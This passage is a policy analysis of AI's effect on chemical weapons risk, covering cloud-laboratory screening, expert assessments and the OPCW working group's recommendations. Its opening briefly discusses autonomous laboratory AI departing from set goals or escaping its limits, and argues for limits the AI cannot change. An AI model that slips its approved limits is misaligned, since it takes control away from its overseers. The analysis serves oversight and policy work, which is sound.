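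This advice is good, but it is hard to follow when a machine designs its own next experiment. The mobile robot averaged 86 experiments a day. A person who had to approve each one would either slow the work badly or start approving them unread. It is more practical to approve limits in advance, such as the permitted ingredients, temperatures and quantities, and have the system pause for approval before going outside them. That would suit the optimisation work most of these laboratories do, but it would suit a laboratory that designs new molecules much less, because the reviewer cannot know beforehand which molecules it will propose.

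Tobias and Wahab thought that the specialised programs running most laboratories in 2025 were nowhere near capable of escaping their limits. But they thought general-purpose models, which are more complex and less well understood, might soon become the norm, and warned that this would raise the risk of a system departing from its set goals. GPT-5's work at Ginkgo is a move towards general-purpose models, which strengthens the case for limits that the AI cannot change.

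### What is known about customer screening

There is some evidence that providers screen their customers, but almost none about how well they do it. Brockmann and colleagues report that publicity about security risks led at least some cloud laboratories to screen the experiments customers request. At a 2024 US National Academies workshop, American cloud laboratories said that working with the authorities had helped them improve customer vetting and security measures for experiments. One major provider also belongs to an industry group that screens orders for synthetic DNA, but this membership does not show how the provider handles toxic chemicals.

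Emerald Cloud Lab's *ECL Terms of Service Agreement* gives the company the right to inspect experiments for dangerous materials and to destroy or return samples it considers a safety or security risk. These are strong powers, but the agreement doesn't show whether the company uses them. According to the forum post, providers also ask about a customer's procedure and goals, and starting work with one is more like establishing a client relationship than opening an account. This process is probably a real obstacle today, but it exists partly because the technology is awkward to use. The obstacle could shrink as the software improves, unless providers decide to keep asking these questions.

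Brockmann and colleagues doubt that screening can catch everything. They think it is unclear how far a provider could verify a customer's stated affiliation, and they expect such checks to hinder small groups more than governments. Apart from requests that involve listed chemicals, providers have few warning signs to look for, particularly when the work concerns a new molecule. Start-ups may also have no staff responsible for screening.

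None of these accounts gives the number of customers or orders a laboratory has turned away. A low number would be hard to interpret anyway, because it could result from honest customers or careless checks. Governments could learn more by arranging harmless test orders that laboratories ought to question, with the owners' consent, and counting how many laboratories do so.

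## What have chemical security experts outside the OPCW concluded?

Government advisers, terrorism specialists and campaigners assessed AI's effect on chemical weapons before the OPCW's working group reported. Most thought AI makes information and molecular designs easier to get. They disagreed about how much that matters, and several hardly separated chemistry from biology.

### The State Department's advisers

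In October 2022 the US State Department asked its International Security Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, how AI and related technologies would affect arms control. The board's report came out in November 2023. According to Nextgov's *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*, the board thought AI was "likely to lower barriers to biological and chemical weapons development". It expected AI to speed up work on new weapons by reducing the research needed to find candidates.

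The 2022 drug-discovery experiment supports that reasoning for candidate molecules, but not for the rest of weapons development. The board itself said that the risks at the intersection of AI and biotechnology, and their timing, were uncertain, and noted that the US government had no agreed approach to them.

These warnings mention chemistry alongside biology but contain little else about it. The board wanted the State Department to work more closely with biotechnology companies and to prepare with allies for harmful uses of AI in biotechnology. Nextgov's account of the recommendations includes nothing specific to chemical suppliers or synthesis software. It gives more detail on nuclear weapons, where the board wanted AI to help detect secret programmes.

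### The Homeland Security report

The Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction wrote a report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, as President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required. The office finished the 24-page report in late April 2024, and the department released it on 21 June, according to MeriTalk. Mary Ellen Callahan, who led the office, said in a podcast on Audioboom that her staff had talked to every major developer of large language models, and to allies, trade associations, think tanks and academics. This wide consultation gathered opinions but no measurements.

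A US Department of Homeland Security office concluded that public AI tools could make it easier for attackers to learn about the composition, development and delivery of chemical and biological weapons, according to Nextgov's *DHS report details AI’s potential to amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024). Access to a laboratory was still an obstacle, but the office thought cloud laboratories might let attackers develop parts of a weapon remotely, and possibly anonymously. The office seems to overstate the anonymity that commercial providers allow, since they ask for personal details and a means of payment, although a customer can lie about both.

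Callahan said in an interview with Nover, in *How the Department of Homeland Security's WMD office sees the AI threat*, that she expected AI to lower barriers for everybody, including people with bad intentions. But she said that studying the subject had left her "more sanguine", partly because physically creating these weapons "remains hard". Her office hoped to stop attackers at several stages, starting when they were still looking for ideas.

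She also said the office put chemistry and biology together because AI had advanced further in those two fields, some models already contained chemical and biological formulas, and the Department of Energy was preparing a separate classified report on nuclear and radiological threats. The grouping is therefore not evidence that AI helps equally with a nerve agent and a virus.

In its proposals, the office called for guidance on AI models built specifically for chemistry and on keeping sensitive chemical data out of the public material used to train language models. Axios' *DHS* (2024), however, presented the whole report as a story about biosecurity, so a reader might not have learned that the report covered chemical weapons in any detail.

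Callahan said the legal authority for the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, a US security programme for sites that hold dangerous chemicals, had expired, and that it would be "great" to have the programme back. This gap has little to do with AI, but if chemical weapons remain hard to make partly because the materials are hard to get, weaker protection of those materials could matter more than improvements in chatbots.

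### The National Academies on chemical terrorism

The clearest verdict on AI in chemistry came from a committee reviewing US strategies against chemical terrorism. A 2021 US defence law had called for the independent review, and the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, appointed the committee. It examined strategy documents, questioned federal agencies and used databases of past attacks. Its discussion of AI is short but mostly about chemistry.

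In National Academies' *Chemical Terrorism* (2024), the committee accepted that AI "significantly" lowers the barriers to designing very toxic compounds on a computer. An attacker would still need advanced chemistry, engineering skill, materials and a way to handle the product safely. All of this is difficult with a known chemical and harder with a new one whose properties nobody has studied. The committee also gave three reasons why terrorists were unlikely to try:

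- Other highly toxic chemicals are easier to get.
- Few terrorists would have access to specialised AI.
- The necessary precursors are hard to obtain.

It concluded that turning AI-predicted structures into weapons was unlikely in the near term, which it put at about five years.

This conclusion covers only new molecules that a program has designed, not cases where a person asks a general-purpose model for help with a known agent. The committee said only two things about language models: that their safeguards were modest, and that the information on the web was so poor that it was unclear whether the models would increase the risk of effective attacks.

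About half of the five years had passed by late 2026, and two of the committee's four reasons have weakened. Access to AI is no longer much of a limit, because anyone can run some planning programs for free. Poor information on the web is also a weaker reason now, since the average model beat unaided chemistry graduates on Scale AI's test. The other two reasons still hold, although a better model might suggest a route that needs different precursors.

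### What past attacks suggest

The committee bases its scepticism largely on terrorists' past use of chemicals. Between 1990 and 2020, terrorists killed at least 150 people with chemicals, and possibly more than 900, and injured at least 2,400. More than half of the recorded plots led to an attack, but researchers could confirm deaths in only about 12 per cent of the attacks and injuries in about 40 per cent. Fewer than a dozen perpetrators caused most of the casualties.

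Federal agencies told the National Academies committee that terrorists tend to misuse ordinary industrial chemicals when an opportunity comes up. A person who plans to steal or buy an industrial chemical has little use for a program that designs molecules or plans syntheses. AI would matter more to the rare group that tries to make a chemical that is hard to produce, and the casualty figures are a reason to worry about such groups.

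The committee also cited a study of 486 people who had pursued chemical or biological weapons, 87 of whom had pursued only biological ones. Those with more education were more likely to succeed in using an agent. This could be a reason to take AI seriously, since a model can supply some of the knowledge that a degree provides. But the successful attackers also tended to be older and to have worked on their plans for longer, so education may partly reflect patience, money or maturity. Only nine of the 58 people whose field of study was known had studied chemistry or a related subject.

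The committee also observed that the groups most able to make unconventional weapons have often been the least interested in them, sometimes because a state sponsor restrains them, while the most interested groups have often lacked the ability. It said this pattern could break if, for example, a motivated group became more capable. The committee did not tie this point to AI, but AI is an obvious possible cause of such a change, which is a reason for more concern. Technology could also change motives, because an attack that looks feasible may attract people who had never considered it.

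The committee expected new agents to come mostly from governments and thought terrorists might then obtain the materials, technology or expertise. If so, AI could increase the danger from terrorism by helping a state develop something that later leaked, even if no terrorist ever used a design program. Detecting state programmes would then also help defend against terrorism. Koblentz (2026) has since warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

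### A sceptic from chemical defence

In European Security & Defence's *Doomsday or business as usual* (2024), the chemical defence writer Dan Kaszeta called the worries about AI "slightly overblown". He argued that nearly every compound is poisonous at some dose, so a program that generates thousands of molecules will inevitably generate poisons, as would a student with modest training. Some of the designs would also be absurd. A program might propose a compound of promethium, an element so rare that Earth holds only 500 to 600 grams of it.

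Kaszeta is right that a long list of toxic molecules is not impressive in itself. But he went too far in saying that "all of the small molecules are already spoken for" and that there was limited scope for new ones. According to the National Academies, chemists have made or isolated more than 200 million of the more than 100 billion chemicals possible in theory, or about one in 500. He may still be right about the simplest molecules.

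Governments that built chemical weapons learned a great deal about producing them, but his most original argument was that an AI model cannot learn from most of the really useful records, which he thought were on paper in archives, some of them secret and some handwritten. This fits the history of Aum Shinrikyo, which had a synthesis route to sarin but could not run its factory.

The argument would fail if a model could use general chemical engineering to work out what the archives record. Anthropic's September 2026 tests showed little sign of this, as specialists caught the company's model making tenfold errors of scale. Kaszeta also found an AI system's answers of little use when he asked it how to make a molecule, but this is weaker evidence because he was writing in February 2024 and models have improved a great deal since.

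He also argued that chemical attacks are usually more expensive, less reliable and more dependent on the weather than conventional ones. Terrorists would still find guns and explosives far easier, even with a chatbot's help. That is a good reason to expect few attempts, but it applies less to a group like Aum, whose leaders wanted chemical weapons even though easier ones existed.

Kaszeta worried more about AI-made evidence of attacks that never happened. People already pass off old pictures as evidence of new chemical attacks. A search for the original image can expose these fakes, but an entirely new fake has no original. AI can also invent laboratory data. Faking evidence requires no precursors, laboratory or chemical skill, so it avoids the practical obstacles to making real weapons. It could still cause serious trouble for the OPCW, which investigates reports of chemical weapons use.

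### Scientists' meetings and campaigners' statements

Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that helped to prompt the 2022 experiment, deliberately considers chemistry and biology together at its conferences. *Spiez CONVERGENCE* (2026) describes the series as a forum for exchanging information about how advances where scientific fields meet may affect the chemical and biological weapons treaties and export controls. *Spiez CONVERGENCE 2018* (Mogl and Schmidt, 2018) reports that the third meeting brought together academics, industry and arms control experts, and covered subjects including genome editing and synthetic biology. Grouping the fields makes sense at these conferences because biotechnology can be used to make chemicals and chemistry to make biological material, but it is less helpful for judging whether a chatbot could help someone produce sarin.

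Unlike a committee asked for a verdict, a forum of this kind exists to compare views. Brackmann and colleagues, three of whom worked at the laboratory, gave a more definite opinion in 2022, saying that known agents remained the easier choice for an attacker.

Chemists have raised the subject in the magazine of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), the world body that standardises chemical names. *New Perspectives on the Fight against Chemical Weapons*, an article published there in 2025, gives AI as one reason not to take the Convention's success for granted. It points to the OPCW's Rabat conference, whose three themes were AI in chemistry, the chemical industry and counterterrorism. The article is not an official IUPAC position.

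Non-governmental organisations have asked for more action but have not offered their own evidence about the risk. Roul and Kiyaei (2024) prepared *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and Chemical Weapons Regulation* for the CWC Coalition, a network of such organisations, as a statement to that year's conference of member states. They listed drones, small automated laboratories, 3D-printed equipment and programs that generate new chemicals, but did not say which was the most dangerous. They asked the OPCW to use AI for detection and to promote research, and wanted states to agree on which uses of AI in the chemical industry are acceptable. They also sought transparency standards for military AI.

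In the next year's statement, *The Intersection of Artificial Intelligence and the Chemical Weapons Convention*, Kiyaei and Roul (2025) reused much of the wording and added requests for a formal role and funding for civil society. They also claimed that recent conferences, the working group and the OPCW's research programme demonstrate that AI risks are advancing faster than oversight. These activities show that the OPCW was paying attention to AI, but not how quickly the risk was growing.

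The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, gives a more alarming assessment in *Chemical & Biological Weapons and Artificial Intelligence*. The paper warns that AI could undo fifty years of progress towards abolishing chemical weapons, but it leads up to this warning by discussing US biodefence strategy and the COVID-19 pandemic, neither of which is evidence about chemistry.

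### Views from Pakistan and China

Onzila Aziz, a researcher at a strategic studies centre in Pakistan, argues in Modern Diplomacy's *Rethinking Chemical Weapons Governance in the Age of AI* that people with limited expertise can now design toxic chemicals without expert help. She adds that AI can find synthesis routes that avoid controlled precursors and that drones can make attacks easier. She wants the Convention to govern AI design and synthesis tools as well as chemicals. CISS's *From Sarin to Software*, also from Pakistan, likewise warns that AI has exposed gaps in the Convention.

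Her main example is the 2022 experiment, which is weak evidence for this because its users were experts and nobody tested the molecules. She argues more convincingly that people can design molecules on any computer, without a laboratory for inspectors to visit. Extending the treaty to software would not solve this by itself, because inspectors could not search the world's private computers. It would also raise the question of how to restrict tools that chemists mostly use for medicines and other lawful work.

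Chinese officials have put more weight on the benefits. In June 2025, China and the OPCW held a workshop in Shanghai on the theme "AI for Good and for All", which covered both opportunities and risks, according to the OPCW (2025). MLex's *China urges global exchanges on emerging tech to bolster chemical weapons convention* (2025) reported that Zhang Yunming, a vice minister of industry, called there for more international exchange on emerging technologies and proposed ways to use AI in support of the Convention. Wider exchange can conflict with tighter control of tools, because a state that hopes AI will build up its chemical industry is likely to resist rules that deny it the best software.

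### Why the verdicts differ

The table compares these judgements with the working group's. "Not ranked" means the experts named possible users or dangers without saying which mattered most.

| Assessment | Treatment of chemistry | Whom AI helps most | At which step | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackmann and colleagues, 2022 | Alongside biology, with some separate analysis | Not ranked | Designing molecules | No date |
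| State Department board, 2023 | Mostly named beside biology | Not ranked | Finding candidate weapons | Uncertain |
| Kaszeta, 2024 | Substantial separate analysis | People who spread false claims | Faking evidence of attacks | Already possible |
| Homeland Security, 2024 | Some separate proposals; risks mostly merged | Not ranked | Finding information, perhaps also remote laboratory work | No date |
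| National Academies, 2024 | Separate analysis | Not ranked; terrorists unlikely to gain much | Designing molecules | Weapons from AI designs unlikely for about five years |
| Kiyaei and Roul, 2025 | Named throughout, little analysis | Not ranked | Several, from design to dispersal | Already outpacing oversight |
| Aziz | Separate analysis | People with limited expertise | Design, synthesis and delivery | Now |
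| OPCW working group, 2026 | Detailed separate analysis | People with less training; states and groups not compared | Choosing molecules, planning routes and using remote laboratories | Planning is easier now; no date for weapons |

Some of these disagreements are smaller than they look. The State Department's board warned that barriers would fall, while the National Academies' committee thought that weapons based on AI designs were unlikely for years. They can both be right, because the committee also believed that AI lowered the barrier to design, but found that an attacker would still have most of the work left to do after that.

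More fundamentally, the experts differ in whether they begin with attackers or with tools. The National Academies' committee looked at people who had used chemicals as weapons and found that most had chosen something simple. Aziz and the working group looked at what the software would let a person do. Studying past attackers can miss people who never tried because they lacked the skill, while studying software can identify new abilities but cannot show that anyone wants to use them. An estimate of the risk needs both approaches, and none of these assessments combined them.

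The American assessments came out in 2023 and 2024, before the models that now help with planning and troubleshooting. If the same experts repeated the work today, they would probably worry more about access to knowledge. They would have less reason to change their views on precursors, equipment and production, because the published evidence on those has changed much less.

Homeland Security and the National Academies' committee also had different tasks. The White House wanted Homeland Security to identify dangers and propose safeguards, so leaving out a threat would have been a far more serious mistake than including one too early. The committee had to judge whether existing strategies fitted the threat, so it had more reason to say what was unlikely. It recommended that intelligence agencies keep monitoring whether terrorists take an interest in emerging technologies.

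## What did the OPCW's advisers recommend against misuse, and what has been done?

The working group made 16 recommendations, only four of which deal mainly with misuse. Seven are about how the OPCW could use AI in its own inspections, paperwork and training. Another four cover both benefits and risks. The remaining one is for the OPCW to use AI to work out which new chemical weapons might appear. All 16 ask the OPCW or its member states to act, because the OPCW has no power over the companies that make the software.

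The table uses the five groups in the OPCW report. The last column is a judgement based on the wording of each recommendation.

| Group | No. | What the working group recommended | Main aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued monitoring | 1 | Keep following AI and its effects on the OPCW's work | Both |
| | 2 | Formally monitor automated laboratories and learn to assess them | Misuse |
| Outreach and engagement | 3 | Strengthen ties with United Nations bodies, AI safety efforts and others | Both |
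| | 4 | Keep a list of vendors of AI synthesis tools and raise the risks with them | Misuse |
| | 5 | Build partnerships with AI developers, chemists and journals | Misuse |
| | 6 | Develop a list of signs that someone is misusing AI | Misuse |
| Verification | 7 | Use AI to help process declarations | Own use |
| | 8 | Look for other parts of verification that AI could improve | Own use |
| | 9 | Test or develop AI for detecting and identifying chemicals | Own use |
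| Readiness and training | 10 | Hire AI specialists | Own use |
| | 11 | Train staff with AI-supported virtual reality and similar tools | Own use |
| | 12 | Simulate chemical plants and incidents for training | Own use |
| | 13 | Provide staff with a secure chatbot | Own use |
| | 14 | Map the chemicals related to known agents, and possible new routes to those agents | Own use, against misuse |
| Capacity building | 15 | Create an AI training programme for member states | Both |
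| | 16 | Pair states that are advanced in AI with states that are not | Both |

The group's terms of reference called for short-term and long-term actions, but its list of recommendations does not separate the two. The list also has no cost estimates, deadlines or order of priority, which matters because the OPCW cannot afford to start on everything at once.

### Keeping watch

The group's first recommendation was for assessments to continue after its mandate ended in December 2025, because it concluded that no single assessment could stay sufficient for long. It suggested regular reviews by Secretariat staff, meetings of experts, small focus groups of the Scientific Advisory Board, or some mixture of these.

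The group also pointed out that many of the important advances in AI come from outside chemistry, while the OPCW's expertise is mostly in chemistry. A specialist who reads only chemistry journals could easily miss a new general-purpose model that is good at planning syntheses.

The recommendation does not say how often reviews should happen or what findings should lead to action, so a yearly review that nobody acted on would satisfy it. Agreeing on triggers in advance would be more useful. For example, the Secretariat could commit to briefing member states whenever a leading developer reports that its model gives significant help with chemical weapons, or a cloud laboratory starts offering complex syntheses to customers it has not checked. Without triggers, the default deadline is the Board's report for the next Review Conference, due in about 2028.

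The group was more specific about automated laboratories. It wanted the Secretariat to stay in regular contact with the leading developers, carry out periodic technical assessments and run exercises based on realistic cases. The exercises are the most valuable of these measures, because there is little public evidence on how well laboratories screen their customers. But the OPCW would need the laboratories' cooperation, because its routine inspections would rarely cover them.

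### What a vendor list can achieve

The group wanted the Secretariat to keep an up-to-date list of companies and projects that offer AI tools for planning syntheses, with special attention to those that anyone can use without verification. The list would show what is available, which vendors already have safeguards and whom the OPCW should talk to first. The group stressed that listing a vendor would not mean endorsing it.

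It also said the OPCW might ask vendors to confirm a user's identity and, where appropriate, the user's employer and purpose, to block requests for prohibited or especially hazardous chemicals, and to test new models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. The group took the idea of testing from a study of biological AI models, and said only that similar approaches "may be relevant" to chemistry.

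Suppose the Secretariat found 40 vendors, wrote to the 25 that didn't check customers' identities, and ten of those introduced checks. Anyone who wanted to avoid the checks could still use the other 15, and the ten might lose honest customers who found the checks inconvenient. Voluntary measures have this problem in any competitive market. Free programs that people run on their own computers are even harder to address this way, since there may be no vendor to write to.

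The list would still have some value. Some would-be attackers will not try several vendors, and a vendor that knows its customers can help the police later. The list would be most useful to governments, which have power over vendors on their territory but cannot write sensible rules without knowing what those vendors do. However, the recommendation mentions only raising awareness among the companies and encouraging them to manage the risks actively.

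The group did not say whether the list should be public. A public list of tools that don't require checks on users would also help people who want such a tool to find one. The Secretariat could publish the general findings and share the tools' names only with governments and the vendors.

The OPCW already has a model for this kind of voluntary work. According to an annual note on counterterrorism by the OPCW (2026), experts meeting in Nairobi in February 2025 agreed on draft "Know Your Customer" guidelines for companies that sell chemicals, and a wider group of experts from member states reviewed them that December. The guidelines, aimed at smaller companies and states with limited resources, are meant to help sellers avoid supplying toxic chemicals, or ingredients for explosives or drugs, to people who would misuse them. A similar guide for software vendors, many of which are probably also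 small, would be a modest extension of the Secretariat's existing work. However, a software vendor may know only a customer's email address, without the delivery address that a chemical seller has.

### Developers, journals and codes of conduct

In recommendations 3 and 5, the group advised the OPCW to join discussions on AI governance, particularly those that cover chemical risks, and suggested that it could contribute to certification standards for preventing misuse. The group did not expect the OPCW to have "a seat at every table".

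The OPCW would be useful in groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, through which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI discuss safety. The group noted that the forum is concerned that general-purpose models may make it easier to design chemical weapons. The companies' published tests cover chemistry much less than biology, and the OPCW employs people who know how states have made, hidden and destroyed chemical weapons. They could help judge whether a test measures something that matters. This would cost little and need no new legal powers, but the companies would have to want the help.

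The group based its hopes for wider partnerships partly on earlier work with chemists. In 2005 the OPCW and the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry held a workshop on education and codes of conduct. Members of a later OPCW advisory board on education helped write The Hague Ethical Guidelines, a set of principles for the responsible practice of chemistry. The group also cited research that found codes work best when scientists, policymakers and security experts keep talking.

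These codes can teach honest people to notice a danger, which the drug designers behind the 2022 experiment said they had failed to do. The codes will not restrain someone who wants to make a weapon. They reach chemists through universities and professional societies, but many AI developers are not chemists and do not belong to those societies. The group observed that traditional outreach no longer reaches everyone it needs to.

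Journals have more direct influence, since an editor can ask for changes before a paper appears. The editor and reviewers of the 2022 paper, for example, cut details of the method. The group also cited a 2025 US National Academies workshop for editors and professional societies on publishing computer models of biological agents. But scientists can also post papers and code online without a journal, so a policy that covers only journals would miss a lot of AI research.

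### Who would see the warning signs?

Recommendation 6 asks the OPCW to develop a list of indicators that would help national authorities recognise the misuse of AI, whether deliberate or accidental. The group offered four examples:

- somebody acquires or makes toxic chemicals, or new relatives of them, without a legitimate reason
- a synthesis-planning service receives unusual patterns of queries
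- somebody uses anonymous access to software for sensitive queries
- somebody rapidly develops new precursors or intermediate chemicals

A chemical supplier or a police officer might notice the first signal. The second and third would appear in software companies' records, and the fourth in the records of a software company or a laboratory. The list is for governments, but they normally see few of these signals.

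For the indicators to work, a company would have to know which ones to look for, decide when a case was serious enough to report, and report it to an authority able to respond. Privacy law may limit what the company can pass on. If the customer, the software company and the laboratory are in three countries, it may be unclear which authority should receive the report. The recommendation covers none of these problems. It suggests workshops with experts from member states to draw up the list of indicators, and does not mention experts from the companies, although a government could send some.

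False alarms would be a serious problem. Toxicologists, designers of gas detectors and military doctors have good reasons to ask about very poisonous chemicals. If one user in 100,000 had bad intentions and an indicator wrongly flagged only one honest user in 1,000, it would flag about 100 innocent users for every guilty one. A company could reduce that number by combining several indicators and considering what it knows about the customer, but it knows least about anonymous users.

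The indicators could not help with programs that people run privately, and attackers could also read any detailed list the OPCW published. The group wanted experts to keep updating the list as a "living resource", which would help somewhat.

Countries' ability to respond also varies widely. According to the OPCW's counterterrorism note, 131 member states had reported laws covering all the basic measures the Convention requires, 36 had reported laws covering only some of them, and 26 had reported no such law or had not answered. Officials in up to 62 countries may therefore lack the full legal means to act on an accurate warning. Helping those countries complete their laws may do more against misuse of AI than a better list of indicators, and it would also help against chemical weapons developed without AI.

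### A map that could help the wrong people

Recommendation 14 is the boldest and riskiest. The group asked the Secretariat to explore whether AI could map the chemicals related to known agents and predict their properties, and whether it could find new routes to known agents, particularly from chemicals outside the Schedules. The aim is to prepare detection and protection before a new agent appears. The summary table lists this recommendation under organisational readiness and training, next to the staff chatbot, where a reader looking for the sensitive recommendations could easily miss it.

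The argument in favour is that attackers can already run such searches with widely available tools, so the OPCW would gain nothing by refusing to run them itself. If inspectors knew that an ordinary industrial chemical could replace a controlled one, they could watch for it.

However, the OPCW's results would probably be better than an attacker's, because its experienced weapons chemists would remove the software's errors and rank what was left. An amateur lacks that help, so making the map more useful for defence would also increase the damage it could do if it leaked.

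The group wrote that predictions of this kind could prepare the Secretariat and member states for new agents. That seems to imply sharing at least some results, but not all of the OPCW's 193 members have complied with the Convention. OPCW investigators have found that Syria's armed forces used chemical weapons while Syria was a member. Giving every government the full results would therefore be reckless, but giving them only to some would cause a political dispute in an organisation that treats its members as equals.

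Keeping everything in The Hague also carries risks. In the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), Fernando Arias reported that staff had blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails since the Council's previous session, in October 2025, and had stopped an advanced malware campaign. He warned that a successful campaign of this sort could give attackers full control of the OPCW's information systems or expose confidential information.

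The OPCW keeps its most sensitive information on computers with no connection to outside networks, and the working group wanted any AI that handles such information to run on those computers. The recommendation for a staff chatbot includes this condition, but the one for the map omits it and doesn't specify who may see the results or how long the OPCW should keep them.

A sensible way to limit the danger would be to separate results that help identify a chemical from those that help make it. Predicted chemical fingerprints help a laboratory recognise an unknown sample but are of little use for making the chemical, so the OPCW could share them fairly widely. Synthesis routes are most useful to someone who wants to make the chemical. A very small team could study them, tell governments only which materials deserve more attention, and then destroy the details, though even the names of those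 materials would reveal something. Since the group only asked the Secretariat to "explore the utility" of the idea, member states still have time to settle these rules before anyone produces a complete map.

### Help for member states

The proposed training programme (recommendation 15) has six parts, and only one is about recognising misuse. The others cover the latest abilities of AI, how to organise and protect data, simulations for chemical emergencies, and safe practice in research and industry. Because poorer states could not do everything, the group advised them to start with basic data management and training in recognising misuse.

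The group also proposed a central collection of anonymised data that all member states could use to develop AI for work related to the Convention. Anonymising data hides which company or state supplied it, but does not make the chemistry less sensitive. Data useful for predicting the toxicity of nerve agents would need much tighter control than data about factory safety.

Recommendation 16 would pair states that are advanced in AI with others still building their skills. The group modelled it on an OPCW scheme that it considers a proven success. Since 2002, experienced chemical laboratories in that scheme have advised less experienced ones through visits, mentoring and help with equipment.

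AI may be harder to teach in this way. A laboratory can check its progress by analysing a test sample and comparing its answer with the right one, but there is no equally simple way to tell whether a government is ready to use AI responsibly. The advanced partner would also pass on skills that people can misuse, and some governments may hesitate to share their best tools. But states are more likely to cooperate on indicators and controls if they also receive something they want, which for many is access to the technology.

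### What the OPCW may and may not do

The working group accepted that governing the misuse of AI lies outside the OPCW's mandate, and it did not ask for a wider one. But it thought that effective oversight required "more than passive observation", and that the OPCW was well placed to help close gaps between other bodies' rules. In slides on its work, OPCW's *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the group describes its assessment as purely scientific and technical and leaves political questions to the Director-General and member states.

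Some outsiders want to go further. Onzila Aziz, for example, would extend the Convention to AI design and synthesis tools. There is a reasonable case for this, since the Convention already bans developing chemical weapons and more of that development can now happen on a computer. No other international body has the OPCW's knowledge of chemical weapons. If the OPCW leaves the subject to general discussions of AI, chemistry may get little attention.

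The case against new powers is stronger, and mostly practical. Private computers are difficult to inspect, and the Secretariat has few AI specialists, which is why the group told it to hire some. New powers would also need the support of states that see AI mainly as a way to develop their chemical industries.

The Secretariat has little freedom to act even on alleged chemical attacks, which are plainly within its remit. In March 2026 Arias told the Council that he was seriously concerned by allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, but that the Secretariat had no authority to act there on its own initiative. States that control investigations of alleged attacks so tightly are unlikely to let the Secretariat regulate software companies.

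A wider mandate may not be necessary, because Article VI of the Convention already requires each state to take the necessary measures to ensure that toxic chemicals and their precursors are developed, made and used only for permitted purposes. According to the OPCW's counterterrorism note, this duty goes beyond physical security and covers how a country manages chemicals throughout their life, starting with research and development. It leaves each state to decide which regulations, policies and risk assessments it needs. A government could reasonably conclude that it needs rules for vendors of synthesis software or for cloud laboratories. Member states could agree on guidance for such rules without amending the treaty, and the OPCW could help write it. The rules would differ between countries, and some states would have none, but this approach uses powers that governments already have.

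### From publication to the Board

The working group's report is dated 3 March 2026, and the OPCW announced it in a press release on 11 March, according to CBW Events' *OPCW institutional documents*, an online catalogue. The OPCW record shows that the Executive Council was meeting that week and had emerging technologies on its agenda.

In his opening statement, Arias called the report relevant and up to date, and said he wanted member states to have it quickly as a basis for discussion. He said the Scientific Advisory Board still had to adopt it formally and that he would then have to endorse it, so he did not commit himself to any of the 16 recommendations. He also said the Secretariat was alert to the misuse of AI and drones, and announced a technical workshop on drones but not one on AI.

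The Board's next session was scheduled for 5 to 8 May 2026, according to the OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting* (2025). Most of the Board's members had not served on the working group, so the Board's review gave other scientists a chance to object. The Director-General normally answers the Board in writing. In 2025, the Board met in early April and the OPCW published his response in June. If the Board adopted the recommendations and the Director-General endorsed them, they would have more authority inside the OPCW, though not over member states.

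### What governments want from it

Germany was among the most enthusiastic. In *Statement of Dr. Nikolaus J. Korczynski*, Korczynski (2026) told the Council that Germany welcomed the "well-balanced" recommendations and looked forward to "concrete steps" by the Secretariat. He spoke first about how AI could find patterns in the OPCW's data that people would miss, and turned to the risks near the end. He also welcomed the creation of OPCW posts for an AI adviser and a biochemistry adviser.

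Cyprus's ambassador, Attas (2026), delivered the *Statement of the European Union*, which welcomed the efforts of the Board and the Secretariat to map the risks and opportunities of AI. Thirteen other countries, including Norway and Ukraine, supported the statement. Together with the EU's 27 members, they make up about a fifth of the OPCW's membership, which is a useful base of support but far short of a two-thirds majority.

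China has concentrated on sharing the technology. In September 2026 it hosted a four-day workshop in Hangzhou on AI in chemical safety and security, with nearly 50 participants from 31 countries. The theme was "Trustworthy AI for responsible use", and the programme included tabletop exercises. Xinhua's *China to promote int'l cooperation in creating AI public goods* (2026) reported that Xie Yuansheng, a vice minister of industry, offered to help develop AI tools that all countries could use to support the ban on chemical weapons, and to help developing countries catch up in digital skills. Xie said AI brought both challenges and opportunities.

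These positions are compatible. Germany wants a more capable Secretariat, and China wants to spread capability among member states, so between them they support most of the list. But neither Korczynski's statement nor Xie's reported remarks included a request for OPCW powers over AI companies. The recommendations that everybody likes are the ones that provide new tools or training. Vendor checks and reports of suspicious users would burden companies, and many of the leading AI companies are in the United States and China.

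The United States helped fund the working group, but Koblentz reported that by October 2026 it had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. This makes American funding for carrying out the group's advice less certain, though it does not show that Washington opposes the advice.

In its *Statement to the 30th Session of the Conference of States Parties*, delivered in November 2025 before the group had finished its work, the UK government praised Arias's leadership on emerging technologies and said it looked forward to the results of the Board's review. It also called for adequate resources for verification and welcomed a plan for 241 industry inspections in 2027.

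### What has started, and what it would cost

Training for member states has made the most visible progress, and it began before the group reported. The OPCW's counterterrorism note describes the June 2025 workshop in Shanghai, which the Secretariat organised with China, as the OPCW's first capacity-building programme dedicated to AI. The Hangzhou workshop continued this work. The group proposed a lasting programme and partnerships between pairs of states, which the two workshops do not yet provide. The Secretariat could also add AI to events it already runs, such as the workshop on the peaceful uses of chemistry that it held with South Korea in Seoul in October 2025 and the yearly meeting of the national authorities that carry out the Convention. That meeting brought together 141 member states in November 2025 and discussed AI.

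The new adviser's post is a first step towards hiring specialists and could also help with monitoring AI. In 2025 the OPCW introduced an AI-supported system that searches scientific publications, patents and news for technological trends. Arias presented it mainly as a way to find equipment for inspectors. It could also look for signs of misuse, but someone would have to set it up for that and read the results.

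There has been much less visible progress on the recommendations aimed most directly at misuse. In March, Arias did not mention a vendor list, a set of indicators or a map of possible new agents. The report was only a week old, so his silence is weak evidence that nothing had been done. The Secretariat might also have good reasons to work on the list and the map without announcing it, but the indicators are only useful if it shares them with the people who need them.

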